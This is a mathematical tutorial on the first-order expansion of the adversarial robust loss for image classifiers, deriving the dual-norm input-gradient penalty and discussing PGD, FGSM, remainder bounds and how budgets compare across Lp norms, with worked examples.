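# First-order expansion of the robust loss: the dual-norm penalty on the input gradient

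## What is the robust loss, and why approximate it?

The robust loss of a model on a given input is the largest loss an adversary can cause by changing that input within a fixed limit. Researchers use it mainly for image classifiers, which take an image as a list of pixel values and return a probability for each class. Computing the robust loss exactly is infeasible for neural networks of realistic size, so training and testing rely on approximations. The simplest, the first-order formula, requires only the ordinary loss and one gradient.

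A loss measures how bad a single prediction is. The usual loss for classifiers is cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct class. The loss is about 0.11 when that probability is 90% and about 2.3 when it is 10%. L(x) denotes the loss on an input x, with the correct label and the model's weights held fixed. When the input is unmodified, L(x) is called the clean loss. Ordinary training adjusts the weights to reduce the average clean loss over a set of examples.

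### Small changes and how to measure them

An adversarial example is an input that a model gets wrong because of a small, deliberate change to an original it got right. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) made the image classifier GoogLeNet mislabel a photograph by shifting pixel values by 0.007, about the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record.

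The adversary changes x by adding a perturbation δ, a list of numbers with one for each pixel. Whether δ counts as small depends on the norm, the rule that turns the list into a single size. The table shows the usual norms for a greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels (784 pixels), with values from 0 (black) to 1 (white).

| Norm | Definition | Every pixel changes by 0.1 | One pixel changes by 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
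| L1 | sum of the absolute changes | 78.4 | 1 |
| L2 | square root of the sum of squared changes | 2.8 | 1 |
| L-infinity | largest absolute change to any pixel | 0.1 | 1 |

The perturbation budget ε is the largest size that δ may have, so it has to be stated with a norm. For example, a faint change across the whole image is ten times smaller than one flipped pixel in L-infinity, but 78 times larger in L1. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2019), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, convert between norms by holding the typical change per pixel constant, so an L-infinity budget of ε corresponds to an Lp budget of ε times d^(1/p), where d is the number of pixels. For d = 784 and p = 2 the factor is 28, so the L-infinity budget of 0.1 in the table corresponds to an L2 budget of 2.8.

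Most work on images uses L-infinity. With that norm and ε = 0.1, each pixel may change by up to 0.1 in either direction, independently of the others, so the permitted images fill a box around the original. Goodfellow and colleagues chose this norm because an 8-bit image discards everything below 1/255 of the brightness range, and a classifier should not respond to changes that the camera or file format would discard.

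Experiments often allow much more than that. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used ε = 0.3 on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and 8 brightness levels out of 255 on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. They point out that an adversary who can change every pixel by more than half its range can turn any image uniform grey, so no classifier could recover the label. Even within sensible limits, a norm only crudely approximates human perception. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, defends using a norm on the narrower ground that it makes the adversary's power explicit and reproducible.

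### The worst case as a maximum

With a norm and a budget in place, the robust loss is

L_rob(x) = max L(x + δ), over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

It is never below the clean loss, because the adversary may always choose δ = 0. Adversarial training looks for weights θ that make its average small:

minimise over θ the average, over training examples, of [ max L(x + δ) over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε ].

This is a min-max problem, a type that Mądry and colleagues trace back to Abraham Wald's work in statistics. The adversary solves the inner maximization by finding the most damaging perturbation for the current weights, and the designer solves the outer minimization by choosing weights that limit the damage. In practice, the training program searches for bad perturbations for each batch of images, adds them to the images, and then updates the weights as if the altered images were ordinary data.

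Two different gradients appear in that loop. The weight gradient has one entry per weight, measuring how the loss would respond to a small change in that weight, and training steps against it to lower the loss. The input gradient, g = ∇ₓL(x), has one entry per pixel, measuring how the loss would respond to a small change in that pixel with the weights fixed. An adversary uses it to choose pixel changes that raise the loss. Backpropagation, the standard procedure for differentiating a network, computes both gradients by working backwards from the loss through the layers, and continuing to the pixels gives g. When training has converged, the weight gradient can be near zero while the input gradient is still large on many images.

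Updating the weights at the perturbed images might not lower the robust loss, because the worst perturbation changes when the weights move. Mądry and colleagues appeal to Danskin's theorem, which implies that, for continuously differentiable functions, the weight gradient at an inner maximiser gives a descent direction for the min-max problem. The theorem's assumptions don't hold here, because common neural network components such as ReLU units have kinks and the program finds only approximate maximisers. They therefore defend the method empirically, reporting that the loss on perturbed training images fell consistently in their runs.

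### Why the maximum is hard to find

The loss of a neural network is not concave in δ, so an uphill search is not guaranteed to reach the maximum, as it would be for a concave function. Mądry and colleagues ran uphill searches from many random starting points around the same image and found many separate peaks, far apart. Along the straight line between two peaks, the loss dipped in the middle, which cannot happen with a concave function.

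Nor is this trouble peculiar to deep networks. Lyu, Huang and Liang (2015), in *A Unified Gradient Regularization Family for Adversarial Examples*, note that finding the worst perturbation for a linear regression with a matrix of weights already means maximising a convex function, a bowl instead of a dome. Inside an L-infinity box such a function reaches its maximum at a corner, and a box in 784 dimensions has 2^784 corners. (A linear classifier with a single score escapes the problem, because the signs of its weights identify the right corner at once.)

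The standard search is projected gradient descent, or PGD. The name is a little misleading, since the adversary climbs the loss. For an L-infinity budget it runs as follows:

1. Start from δ = 0 or from a random point in the box.
2. Compute the input gradient at x + δ.
3. Move every pixel by a fixed small step α in the direction of its gradient's sign.
4. Pull any pixel that has left the box back to the boundary, and return to step 2.

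According to *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), approximating the maximum by gradient steps of this kind remains the most common approach. PGD finds a permitted perturbation, so the loss at that perturbation is a lower bound on the robust loss.

It is hard to know how far the loss found by an attack falls below the true maximum. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points for each of several images, and the final losses clustered tightly with no outliers. This is decent evidence that gradient searches all reach about the same loss, but, as they concede, it does not exclude an isolated higher maximum that gradients fail to lead to. The result also depends on the amount of searching. Their MNIST network, which they had trained against PGD, classified 93.2% of test images correctly when the attack took 40 steps from one starting point, but the same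 network classified 89.3% correctly when the attack took 100 steps from each of 20 starting points. Zhao warns against reading a failed attack as evidence of robustness, since the attack may be weak or the model's gradients may be uninformative.

PGD also requires a lot of computation. Each step needs a forward pass to compute the loss and a backward pass to compute the gradient, about as much work as an ordinary training update. Mądry and colleagues used 7 steps per image on CIFAR-10 and 40 on MNIST, so each weight update took roughly 8 and 41 times the usual computation, respectively. Testing can take even more. In *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*, Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025) put the long-standing recommendation at 1,000 steps or more, and calculate that one such test on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, takes as many passes as 100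 rounds of training on it.

*Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (2026) replaces the inner maximisation with perturbations computed from the network's weights using a linear approximation. This takes as much compute as 2.8 PGD steps per epoch (one pass through the training data), 8.7 times less than 40-step training on MNIST. The resulting networks match those from 40-step training for relative L2 budgets up to 0.012 but fall behind at larger ones. Approximations that rest on linearity tend to need little compute and to work well for budgets small enough that the model is nearly linear across them.

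### Robust loss and robust accuracy

Published comparisons usually report robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that a model classifies correctly under every permitted perturbation. Nobody can check every perturbation, so in practice the figure is the share of inputs that the model still classifies correctly under a particular attack. Because an attack such as PGD can miss some adversarial examples, this figure is an upper bound on robust accuracy, whereas the loss PGD finds is a lower bound on the robust loss.

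In *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, Durgule (2026) trained a small network on Fashion-MNIST, a set of 28-by-28 images of clothing. After ordinary training, the network correctly classified 91.61% of the 10,000 clean test images, but none of them under a 20-step PGD attack with ε = 0.1. Adversarial training at ε = 0.1 raised accuracy under that attack to 72.98%, but the adversarially trained network's accuracy fell to 8.35% when the attack budget doubled to 0.2.

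Robust loss only partly determines robust accuracy. If the robust cross-entropy on an image is below 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2), the correct class keeps more than half the probability under every permitted perturbation, so the prediction stays right. If it is above the natural logarithm of the number of classes (1.10 for three classes, 2.30 for ten), some permitted perturbation leaves the correct class with less than an equal share of the probability, so another class is ahead and the prediction is wrong. Between those values, the prediction may or may not stay right under every perturbation. For example, a three-class model might give probabilities of 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33 under one perturbation, with the correct class first, and 0.45, 0.55 and 0 under another. The first has the higher loss, 1.08 against 0.80, but only the second changes the prediction. An adversary who maximises cross-entropy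 would pick the first and miss the adversarial example. *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (2023) identifies this failure as a basic limitation of attacks on the loss.

Loss, unlike accuracy, also depends on the classifier's confidence. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues observe that multiplying all the weights by a constant leaves every classification unchanged but alters the cross-entropy and how much an adversary can increase it. The first-order formula approximates the robust loss, so any conclusion about robust accuracy needs a further argument or a separate measurement.

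### The first-order formula

Over a small enough region, a smooth loss is close to a linear function of the input, and the best perturbation of a linear function is easy to write down. Replacing the loss by its linear approximation around x turns the inner maximum into a formula:

L_rob(x) ≈ L(x) + ε ‖g‖_dual.

The robust loss is approximately the clean loss plus the budget times the dual norm of the input gradient. This dual norm is the largest dot product of the gradient with any vector of norm at most 1. For an L-infinity budget, it is the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. If an image has a clean loss of 0.20, those absolute values add up to 15, and each pixel can change by at most 0.02, the robust loss is approximately 0.20 + 0.02 × 15 = 0.50.

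Evaluating the right-hand side takes one forward and one backward pass, against dozens for a long PGD run. It also replaces a search with an expression that can be analysed, and it isolates the property of the model that matters at small budgets, the size of its input gradient. A designer can add a penalty on this gradient to the training loss and minimise it directly. However, the formula differs from the true robust loss by a remainder. PGD never overestimates the robust loss, but the formula can be too high or too low, because the loss may bend upwards or downwards between x and the edge of the budget.

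In 2014 Goodfellow and colleagues linearised the loss around the input and derived the best L-infinity perturbation, which became the one-step attack known as the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). In 2015 Lyu and colleagues stated the min-max problem for a general Lp budget, linearised the inner problem, and obtained the general dual-norm penalty. Huang and colleagues and Shaham and colleagues also linearised the inner problem that year. Lyu and colleagues did not compare training with the penalty to training on perturbed images. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues noted this and made the comparison in a paper that circulated in 2018 and appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2019. They trained a series of CIFAR-10 networks with each method, at many strengths, to see whether the results agreed as closely as the linear approximation predicts.

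## How does the robust loss turn into a gradient penalty?

To derive the first-order formula, take an input x where the loss is differentiable, with input gradient g. For any perturbation δ,

L(x + δ) = L(x) + g·δ + r(δ).

The dot product g·δ multiplies each pixel's change by its gradient entry and adds up the results. The last term, r(δ), is the error of the linear approximation. Differentiability means that r(δ) shrinks faster than δ, so the ratio r(δ)/‖δ‖ goes to 0 as δ does. The derivation then takes five lines:

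1. L_rob(x) = max [ L(x) + g·δ + r(δ) ] over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε
2. ≈ max [ L(x) + g·δ ] over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, dropping r(δ)
3. = L(x) + max g·δ over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, because L(x) does not depend on δ
4. = L(x) + ε max g·v over ‖v‖ ≤ 1, writing δ as ε times v
5. = L(x) + ε ‖g‖_dual, by the definition of the dual norm

Only the second line is an approximation.

### The dual norm

In symbols, the dual norm of the gradient is

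‖g‖_dual = max g·v, over all v with ‖v‖ ≤ 1.

The dual norm of the input gradient is the fastest rate at which the linear part of the loss can rise per unit of perturbation budget. For an Lp attack, it is the Lq norm of the gradient, where 1/p + 1/q = 1.

The last line of the derivation means that no permitted perturbation raises the linear part by more than ε‖g‖_dual, and that at least one raises it by exactly that much.

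For the upper bound, take any nonzero δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε. The vector δ/‖δ‖ has norm 1, so by definition its dot product with g is at most ‖g‖_dual. Multiplying by ‖δ‖ gives

g·δ ≤ ‖g‖_dual ‖δ‖ ≤ ε ‖g‖_dual.

For Lp norms the first inequality is Hölder's inequality, which Zhao uses to prove the same step.

For the second claim, the vectors with norm at most 1 form a closed and bounded set, and a continuous function on such a set reaches its maximum. So some vector v* in the set satisfies g·v* = ‖g‖_dual. The perturbation δ* = εv* stays within the budget and raises the linear part by ε‖g‖_dual. Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Boosting Adversarial Training with Hypersphere Embedding*, treat v* as a function of the gradient and use it as the direction of each attack step. With an L-infinity budget, v* is the vector of the gradient's signs. For example, if g = (3, −1), then v* = (1, −1) and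 the dual norm is 3 + 1 = 4.

### The exact statement

Let R(ε) be the robust loss at a fixed x as a function of the budget, so that R(0) is the clean loss. If L is differentiable at x, then

[ R(ε) − R(0) ] / ε → ‖g‖_dual as ε shrinks to 0.

The dual norm of the input gradient is the one-sided derivative of the robust loss at zero budget. It is one-sided because the budget can't be negative.

To prove it, choose any small number η > 0. Differentiability guarantees that |r(δ)| ≤ η‖δ‖ once δ is small enough. For budgets that small, every permitted perturbation adds at most ε‖g‖_dual through the linear part and at most ηε through the error, while δ* adds at least ε‖g‖_dual − ηε. Therefore

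ε‖g‖_dual − ηε ≤ R(ε) − R(0) ≤ ε‖g‖_dual + ηε.

Dividing by ε shows that the slope is within η of the gradient's dual norm, where η can be arbitrarily small. The proof requires differentiability only at x, but it does not show how small the budget ε must be for a given η.

Training averages the loss over many examples, and for a finite training set the derivative of the average robust loss is simply the average dual norm. Bartl, Drapeau and colleagues (2020), in *Sensitivity analysis of Wasserstein distributionally robust optimization problems*, prove a related theorem for an adversary with a shared budget. This adversary may change the whole data distribution, as long as it stays within a given Wasserstein distance (a measure of how far data points must move to turn one distribution into another). The budget caps the average of the p-th powers of the perturbation sizes at ε^p, so the adversary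 can save on some images and spend more on others. The derivative of the worst-case loss becomes

( average of ‖g‖_dual^q )^(1/q), with 1/p + 1/q = 1.

Suppose there are two images whose input gradients have dual norms 1 and 7. An adversary with a separate budget of ε for each image can raise the average loss at a rate of (1 + 7)/2 = 4 per unit of ε. With a shared budget and p = 2, the rate is the root mean square, √((1 + 49)/2) = 5. The adversary achieves this rate by changing the first image by 0.2ε and the second by 1.4ε.

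That theorem covers finite p above 1 and requires a gradient norm whose unit ball has no flat sides, which rules out L1 and therefore the usual L-infinity attack. *Wasserstein distributional robustness of neural networks* (Bai, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) states the result for L-infinity as well, and also for p = ∞. When p = ∞, each image has its own budget and the derivative is again the plain average.

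Bartl and colleagues also let the designer choose the best model for each budget. The derivative of the best achievable robust loss is then the smallest gradient norm, averaged as above, among the models that minimise the clean loss. Other models give no first-order gain. In a rough calculation, moving the weights a distance t from a typical minimum of the clean loss raises that loss in proportion to t² and can lower the gradient penalty in proportion to εt. The best t is therefore proportional to ε, and the net reduction in loss is only of order ε². So at very small budgets, most of the benefit comes from choosing the model with the smallest gradients among those that fit the clean data equally well. The theorem assumes that best models exist and converge as the budget shrinks. Cross-entropy can violate this, because on data that a network classifies perfectly, scaling up the final layer's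 weights keeps lowering the loss.

### How large the remainder can be

A bound at a definite budget requires a limit on how fast the gradient changes. Suppose that for every δ within the budget,

‖∇L(x + δ) − g‖_dual ≤ β ‖δ‖.

The gradient is then β-Lipschitz around x, from the attack norm to its dual: the right side measures the move in the attack norm, and the left side measures the change of the gradient in the dual norm. Walking in a straight line from x to x + δ and adding up the difference between the actual slope and the initial slope gives the error of the linear approximation:

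r(δ) = ∫₀¹ [ ∇L(x + tδ) − g ]·δ dt.

By the inequality for dot products proved above, the integrand is at most βt‖δ‖² in absolute value. The integral of t from 0 to 1 is 1/2, so |r(δ)| ≤ β‖δ‖²/2 ≤ βε²/2. Every permitted perturbation obeys this limit, including δ*, and the two-sided argument from the derivative proof now gives

| R(ε) − L(x) − ε‖g‖_dual | ≤ βε²/2.

*Structured Gradient-based Interpretations via Norm-Regularized Adversarial Training* (Gong, Dou and Farnia, 2024) states the L2 version of the bound on r(δ) and describes the error for L-infinity training as order ε². That is correct for a smooth loss, but the constant can be much larger than in the L2 case. An L-infinity perturbation of size ε can have an L2 norm of up to ε√d, where d is the number of pixels, so converting an L2 smoothness constant can multiply the bound by d.

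The bound on the remainder is weaker when the loss is less smooth. If perturbing the input by δ changes the gradient by at most a constant times ‖δ‖^k, for some k between 0 and 1, the remainder is at most of order ε^(1+k). *Principled learning method for Wasserstein distributionally robust optimization with local perturbations* (2020) proves a result of this kind for Wasserstein budgets.

### A worked example

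Let the loss be L = x₁² + x₂² and the input (1.5, −0.5), with perturbations bounded by ε in the L-infinity norm. The clean loss is 2.25 + 0.25 = 2.5. The gradient is (2x₁, 2x₂) = (3, −1), whose L1 norm is 4, so the first-order approximation of the robust loss is 2.5 + 4ε.

The true maximum is easy to find because the two coordinates don't interact. The adversary pushes each one away from zero by ε, reaching (1.5 + ε, −0.5 − ε), and the loss there is

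(1.5 + ε)² + (0.5 + ε)² = 2.5 + 4ε + 2ε².

| Budget ε | Formula | True robust loss | Remainder | Share of the true increase missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2.54 | 2.5402 | 0.0002 | 0.5% |
| 0.1 | 2.90 | 2.92 | 0.02 | 4.8% |
| 0.5 | 4.50 | 5.00 | 0.50 | 20% |
| 1 | 6.50 | 8.50 | 2.00 | 33% |

Multiplying the budget by ten multiplies the remainder by a hundred. The bound is also tight here. Moving both coordinates by ε changes each gradient entry by 2ε, a total of 4ε in L1, so β = 4 and βε²/2 = 2ε².

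If the bowl is turned upside down, the formula overestimates the robust loss. The loss 5 − x₁² − x₂² has the same value and the same dual norm of the gradient at this input, so the formula again gives 2.90 for ε = 0.1, but the true robust loss is 2.88.

Random noise raises the loss far less. If each coordinate moves by +ε or −ε with equal probability, the linear term cancels on average and the average loss is 2.5 + 2ε², or 2.52 for ε = 0.1. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues regard this as the defining difference between adversarial and random noise, because an adversary matches the perturbation to the gradient so that the contributions of the coordinates add up.

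The remainder arises because the slope changes along the adversary's path, while the formula multiplies the whole budget by the slope at the starting point. In the example, the dual norm of the gradient is 4 + 4t after the adversary has moved a distance t, so the loss rises by 6 between t = 0 and t = 1, while the formula gives 4. An attack in several steps follows the changing slope more closely. Pang and colleagues estimate the gain from each step as the step size times the dual norm at the current point, and with ten steps of 0.1 these estimates add up to 5.8. In *Adversarial flows*, Weigand, Roith and Burger (2024) prove that, under certain conditions, signed-gradient attacks approach a continuous path as the steps shrink to zero, and that this path raises the loss as fast as possible for its speed. FGSM covers the whole budget in a single signed-gradient step.

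For a smooth loss, the leading part of the remainder is usually the curvature term in the attack direction, (ε²/2) v*·Hv*, where H is the matrix of second derivatives. In the example, H is twice the identity matrix and v* = (1, −1), which gives 2ε² again. Sauldubois (2026), in *Higher-Order Sensitivity Analysis of Wasserstein and Adapted Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization Problems*, proves the corresponding expansion for Wasserstein budgets, in which inserting the first-order attack into the second-order approximation gives the correct ε² term. The proof requires demanding conditions, including a gradient bounded away from zero and a form of strong concavity that there is no general reason to expect of a network's loss. For L2 budgets, Lyu and colleagues had earlier replaced H with the outer product of the gradient with itself. This gives ε²‖g‖²/2, which is never negative, although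 the true curvature can be.

### Kinks and flat points

Many networks use ReLU units, which output max(0, z) for an input z and so have a kink at z = 0. Between kinks, the network is linear in its input and the loss is smooth. Kinks affect the formula in two ways.

In practice an input x rarely lies exactly on a kink, but if it does, the gradient may not exist. Take L = max(0, x) at x = 0. The robust loss is ε, so its slope is 1, but standard software sets the derivative of a ReLU at zero to 0, and the formula then gives no increase. The dual norm should be replaced by what Weigand and colleagues call the local slope, the largest change per unit of distance over ever shorter moves. They define it for descent, so an adversary applies it to minus the loss. It needs no derivatives, and it equals the dual norm wherever a gradient exists. Bai and colleagues require only that the loss be Lipschitz,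 meaning that its rate of change has an upper limit, but their formula still assumes that the gradient exists at every data point.

A kink near x is a more serious problem. Take the same loss at x = −0.05. The gradient is 0, and the derivative statement is true because an adversary with a budget below 0.05 can't raise the loss. With a budget of 0.1, however, the robust loss is 0.05 while the formula gives 0. The gradient jumps at the kink, so β must be large for inputs just beside it, and the ε² bound no longer helps. If the gradient, wherever it exists within the budget, differs from g by at most J in the dual norm, the same integral gives a cruder bound of Jε on the remainder. This bound has the same order in ε as the penalty, so the formula is reliable only if the jumps are small compared with ‖g‖_dual.

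Where g = 0, the formula gives a robust loss equal to the clean loss. The derivative statement is still correct, but the entire increase is in the remainder. For L = x₁² + x₂² at the origin, the true robust loss is 2ε² and the formula gives 0. Lyu and colleagues set the sign of zero to zero, so a one-step attack from such a point doesn't move. A single zero entry in the gradient causes a milder version of the problem. At (1.5, 0) the gradient is (3, 0), so the one-step attack changes only the first coordinate and misses the ε² that moving the second would add.

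### The weight of the penalty

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues state the first-order formula as their Lemma 2. They define the effect of an attack as the largest change in the loss, whether an increase or a decrease. To first order, this equals the largest increase, because −δ is within the budget whenever δ is. They note that higher-order terms could outweigh the first-order term at a finite budget, and use experiments to argue that in practice they don't.

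Their Proposition 3 applies the lemma to a common form of adversarial training, in which the training program gives equal weight to each clean input and its attacked copy:

½ L(x) + ½ L(x + δ*) ≈ ½ L(x) + ½ [ L(x) + ε‖g‖_dual ] = L(x) + (ε/2) ‖g‖_dual.

The penalty has weight ε/2 because attacked inputs make up only half of the objective. If they make up a share s, the weight is sε, so training on attacked inputs alone, as Mądry and colleagues do, gives the full weight ε. To first order, an equal mix of clean and attacked inputs with budget ε therefore matches training on attacked inputs alone with budget ε/2.

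The three losses match only to first order. In the worked example with ε = 0.1, the penalised loss is 2.70, the robust loss at half the budget is 2.705, and the equal mix is 2.71. With ε = 1, they are 4.5, 5.0 and 5.5. The mix has the largest remainder because it gives half its weight to the robust loss at the full budget, and the remainder grows with the square of the budget.

Proposition 3 compares the values of the objectives, but training uses their gradients with respect to the weights. These gradients also agree to first order in ε if the loss is smooth enough and only one direction v* attains the dual norm. In that case, we can hold v* fixed when differentiating ‖g‖_dual with respect to the weights, by the envelope argument behind Danskin's theorem. Differentiating L(x + εv*) with v* fixed therefore gives the same weight gradient as differentiating L(x) + ε‖g‖_dual, up to terms of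 order ε². Training with the penalty requires differentiating through the input gradient g, which involves second derivatives of the loss, while training on attacked inputs treats the perturbation as a constant and needs only ordinary backpropagation.

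## Why does an L-infinity budget lead to an L1 penalty?

An L-infinity budget limits each pixel separately, so the adversary can change every pixel by the full ε. To first order, changing pixel i by δᵢ raises the loss by gᵢδᵢ. The best choice for that pixel is therefore a change of ε in the direction of the sign of gᵢ, which gains ε|gᵢ|. Adding up the gains over all d pixels gives

ε|g₁| + ε|g₂| + … + ε|g_d| = ε‖g‖₁.

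The absolute values appear because the adversary chooses the sign of each change. The resulting increases in loss add up because changing one pixel doesn't reduce how much the others can change. Under an L1 or L2 budget, the pixels share a single limit, so the adversary has to decide how to divide it among them.

The same result can be shown geometrically. The linear function is constant on each plane perpendicular to g. If we slide such a plane in the direction of g, the last permitted perturbation it touches is the one that increases the function most. For L-infinity, the permitted set is a cube, and the plane leaves it at a corner, where every pixel has changed by the full ε. For L2, the set is a ball, and the plane leaves it at the point in the direction of g. For L1 in three dimensions, the set is an octahedron with its corners on the axes, so the plane leaves it at a point where only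 one pixel has changed, by the full ε.

### One formula for every norm

Lyu and colleagues derived the best perturbation of the linear part for any Lp budget with p above 1:

δᵢ = ε sign(gᵢ) ( |gᵢ| / ‖g‖_q )^(1/(p−1)), with 1/p + 1/q = 1.

They used Lagrange multipliers. At the optimum, an extra bit of budget must earn the same return on every pixel, which requires |gᵢ| to be proportional to |δᵢ|^(p−1). Hence |δᵢ| is proportional to |gᵢ|^(1/(p−1)), and dividing by the Lq norm makes the perturbation exactly ε long. The exponent 1/(p−1) equals q − 1, so the gain is

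g·δ = ε ( |g₁|^q + … + |g_d|^q ) / ‖g‖_q^(q−1) = ε‖g‖_q.

As p approaches infinity, the exponent falls to 0 and the formula becomes ε sign(g), the FGSM perturbation. At p = 2, the exponent is 1 and the perturbation is proportional to the gradient. As p approaches 1, the exponent grows without limit and every entry except the one largest in magnitude shrinks to 0. The table applies the formula to g = (3, −4, 0, 0) with ε = 0.1.

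| Budget norm | Best perturbation | Penalty | First-order gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | (0.1, −0.1, 0, 0) | ε × L1 norm = 0.1 × 7 | 0.7 |
| L2 | (0.06, −0.08, 0, 0) | ε × L2 norm = 0.1 × 5 | 0.5 |
| L1.5 | (0.044, −0.079, 0, 0) | ε × L3 norm = 0.1 × 4.5 | 0.45 |
| L1 | (0, −0.1, 0, 0) | ε × L-infinity norm = 0.1 × 4 | 0.4 |

Under the L-infinity budget, the adversary could also change the last two coordinates by up to 0.1 without affecting the first-order gain, whereas any change there under the other budgets would leave less of the budget for the other coordinates.

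The expression Lyu and colleagues print for p = 1 omits the absolute value and the sign, so taken literally it would select the entry 3 here and gain only 0.3. *Multiple Perturbation Attack* (2022) assumes a single largest entry for simplicity, but if several entries tie, the adversary can split the budget among them in any proportion for the same gain.

Pixel values must stay between 0 and 1, a constraint that the dual norm leaves out. A white pixel cannot get brighter, so if its gradient entry is positive, it contributes nothing to an L-infinity attack, although ε‖g‖₁ still counts it. The penalty therefore overstates the first-order gain on images with many pure black or white pixels, such as MNIST digits. When the pixels share a budget, the adversary can use whatever one pixel leaves unused to change others. Duhme, Eilers and Jiang (2026), in *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary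 Lp Norms in Adversarial Attacks*, use such a step, which caps each pixel's change at the amount it can move before reaching 0 or 1. Under an L1 budget, the adversary pushes the pixel with the largest gradient entry to its limit, then the next largest, and so on until the budget runs out.

### Spread and concentrated gradients

The L1 norm depends heavily on how the gradient is distributed over the pixels. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values. A gradient with an L2 norm of 1 has an L1 norm of √3072 ≈ 55.4 if every entry has absolute value 1/√3072 ≈ 0.018, but an L1 norm of 1 if a single entry is 1 and the rest are 0.

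With ε = 8/255, the first-order increase in the loss is about 1.74 for the spread gradient and 0.03 for the concentrated one. If the model gives the correct class a probability of 90% on the clean image, the first increase would reduce it to about 16%, and the second to about 87%. To first order, an L2 adversary increases the loss equally with either gradient, and an L1 adversary increases it 55 times as much with the concentrated one.

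For any nonzero gradient, the ratio of the L1 norm to the L2 norm lies between 1 and √d. Duhme and colleagues measure how concentrated a perturbation is with the Hoyer measure, which rescales this ratio:

( √d − ‖v‖₁/‖v‖₂ ) / ( √d − 1 ).

The Hoyer value is 0 when all the entries have the same absolute value and 1 when exactly one entry is nonzero. Entries drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean zero give a ratio of L1 norm to L2 norm of about 0.8√d, or 44 in 3,072 dimensions, and a Hoyer value of about 0.2. A gradient with no particular structure is therefore much closer to the case of equal absolute values, and an L-infinity adversary can achieve most of the first-order loss increase possible for a gradient with the same L2 norm.

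### Adversarial and random perturbations

If each pixel instead changes by +ε or −ε at random, the first-order change in the loss, g·δ, averages to zero, as in the earlier worked example. The terms of g·δ are independent, so their variances add up to ε²‖g‖₂² and the standard deviation is ε‖g‖₂.

The standard deviation is 0.03 for both gradients above. The adversarial gain of ε‖g‖₁ is therefore 55 standard deviations above the mean for the spread gradient, but only one for the concentrated gradient. Only one pixel's sign matters for the concentrated gradient, so random noise matches the worst perturbation half the time. For the spread gradient, the chance that noise produces a gain above 0.19 (six standard deviations) is about one in a billion, and 0.19 is only a ninth of the adversarial gain.

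Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that training on random noise is an inefficient defence, because most noise barely raises the loss and some even lowers it. They tested this on MNIST with a maxout network, whose units output the largest of several linear functions. After ordinary training, the network misclassified 89.4% of FGSM images. Training with random ±ε noise on every pixel only reduced the error to 86.2%, whereas training on FGSM images reduced it to 17.9%.

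An L2 adversary's advantage over random noise does not depend on how concentrated the gradient is. A perturbation of L2 length R in a uniformly random direction changes the linear part by about R‖g‖₂/√d, while the best perturbation of that length changes it by R‖g‖₂. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) correspondingly proves that, for linear classifiers, random noise must be longer than the smallest adversarial perturbation by a factor proportional to √d to change a prediction with a given probability.

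*Robustness of classifiers* (2016) considers an adversary who can optimise only within a random subspace of m dimensions. This adversary needs a perturbation about √(d/m) times as long as the unrestricted optimum. With 1% of the dimensions, or 31 for a CIFAR-10 image, the factor falls to 10. An adversary can therefore do much better than noise without controlling every direction.

How the weights are spread over the pixels matters again for noise drawn from an Lp ball. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise* (2018) obtains the factor √d for linear classifiers by assuming a random weight vector, which is spread out with high probability.

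### Comparing budgets across norms

With ε = 0.1 in every norm, the L-infinity box contains the L2 ball, which contains the L1 set, so the L-infinity adversary has more perturbations to choose from. The gains of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.4 in the first table therefore don't show that L-infinity attacks are the most dangerous. The gap between the sets grows with the number of pixels. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes* (2025) uses colour images of 224 by 224 pixels, or 150,528 values. On these images, an L-infinity budget of 3/255 allows perturbations with an L2 norm of up to √150528 × 3/255 ≈ 4.6, nearly 400 times the L-infinity budget.

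Simon-Gabriel and colleagues' rescaling, ε_p = ε_∞ d^(1/p), corrects for this. It also equalises the first-order gains if the gradient is spread evenly. If every entry has absolute value a, the Lq norm is d^(1/q) a, and the gain is

ε_p ‖g‖_q = ε_∞ d^(1/p) × d^(1/q) a = ε_∞ d a,

because 1/p + 1/q = 1. The value of p has dropped out. For a concentrated gradient the gains remain far apart, as the two CIFAR-10-sized gradients show.

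| Attack norm | Rescaled budget | Gain, spread gradient | Gain, concentrated gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | 0.031 | 1.74 | 0.03 |
| L2 | 1.74 | 1.74 | 1.74 |
| L1 | 96.4 | 1.74 | 96.4 |

The last two figures in the right-hand column are impossible for real images. No pixel value can change by more than 1, so the first-order gain from a single pixel with gradient entry 1 is at most 1. To use the full L1 budget of 96.4, the adversary must change at least 97 pixel values.

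Simon-Gabriel and colleagues give a second justification for this scaling, based on the signal-to-noise ratio ‖x‖₂/‖δ‖₂. Keeping this ratio at or above a fixed threshold limits the perturbation's L2 norm, and the largest Lp ball within that limit follows the same scaling. The argument works only for p of 2 or more. Below 2, the perturbation with the largest L2 norm in the Lp ball changes a single pixel, and its L2 norm is ε_p. A fixed threshold would therefore require the L1 budget to equal the L2 budget instead of being √d times larger.

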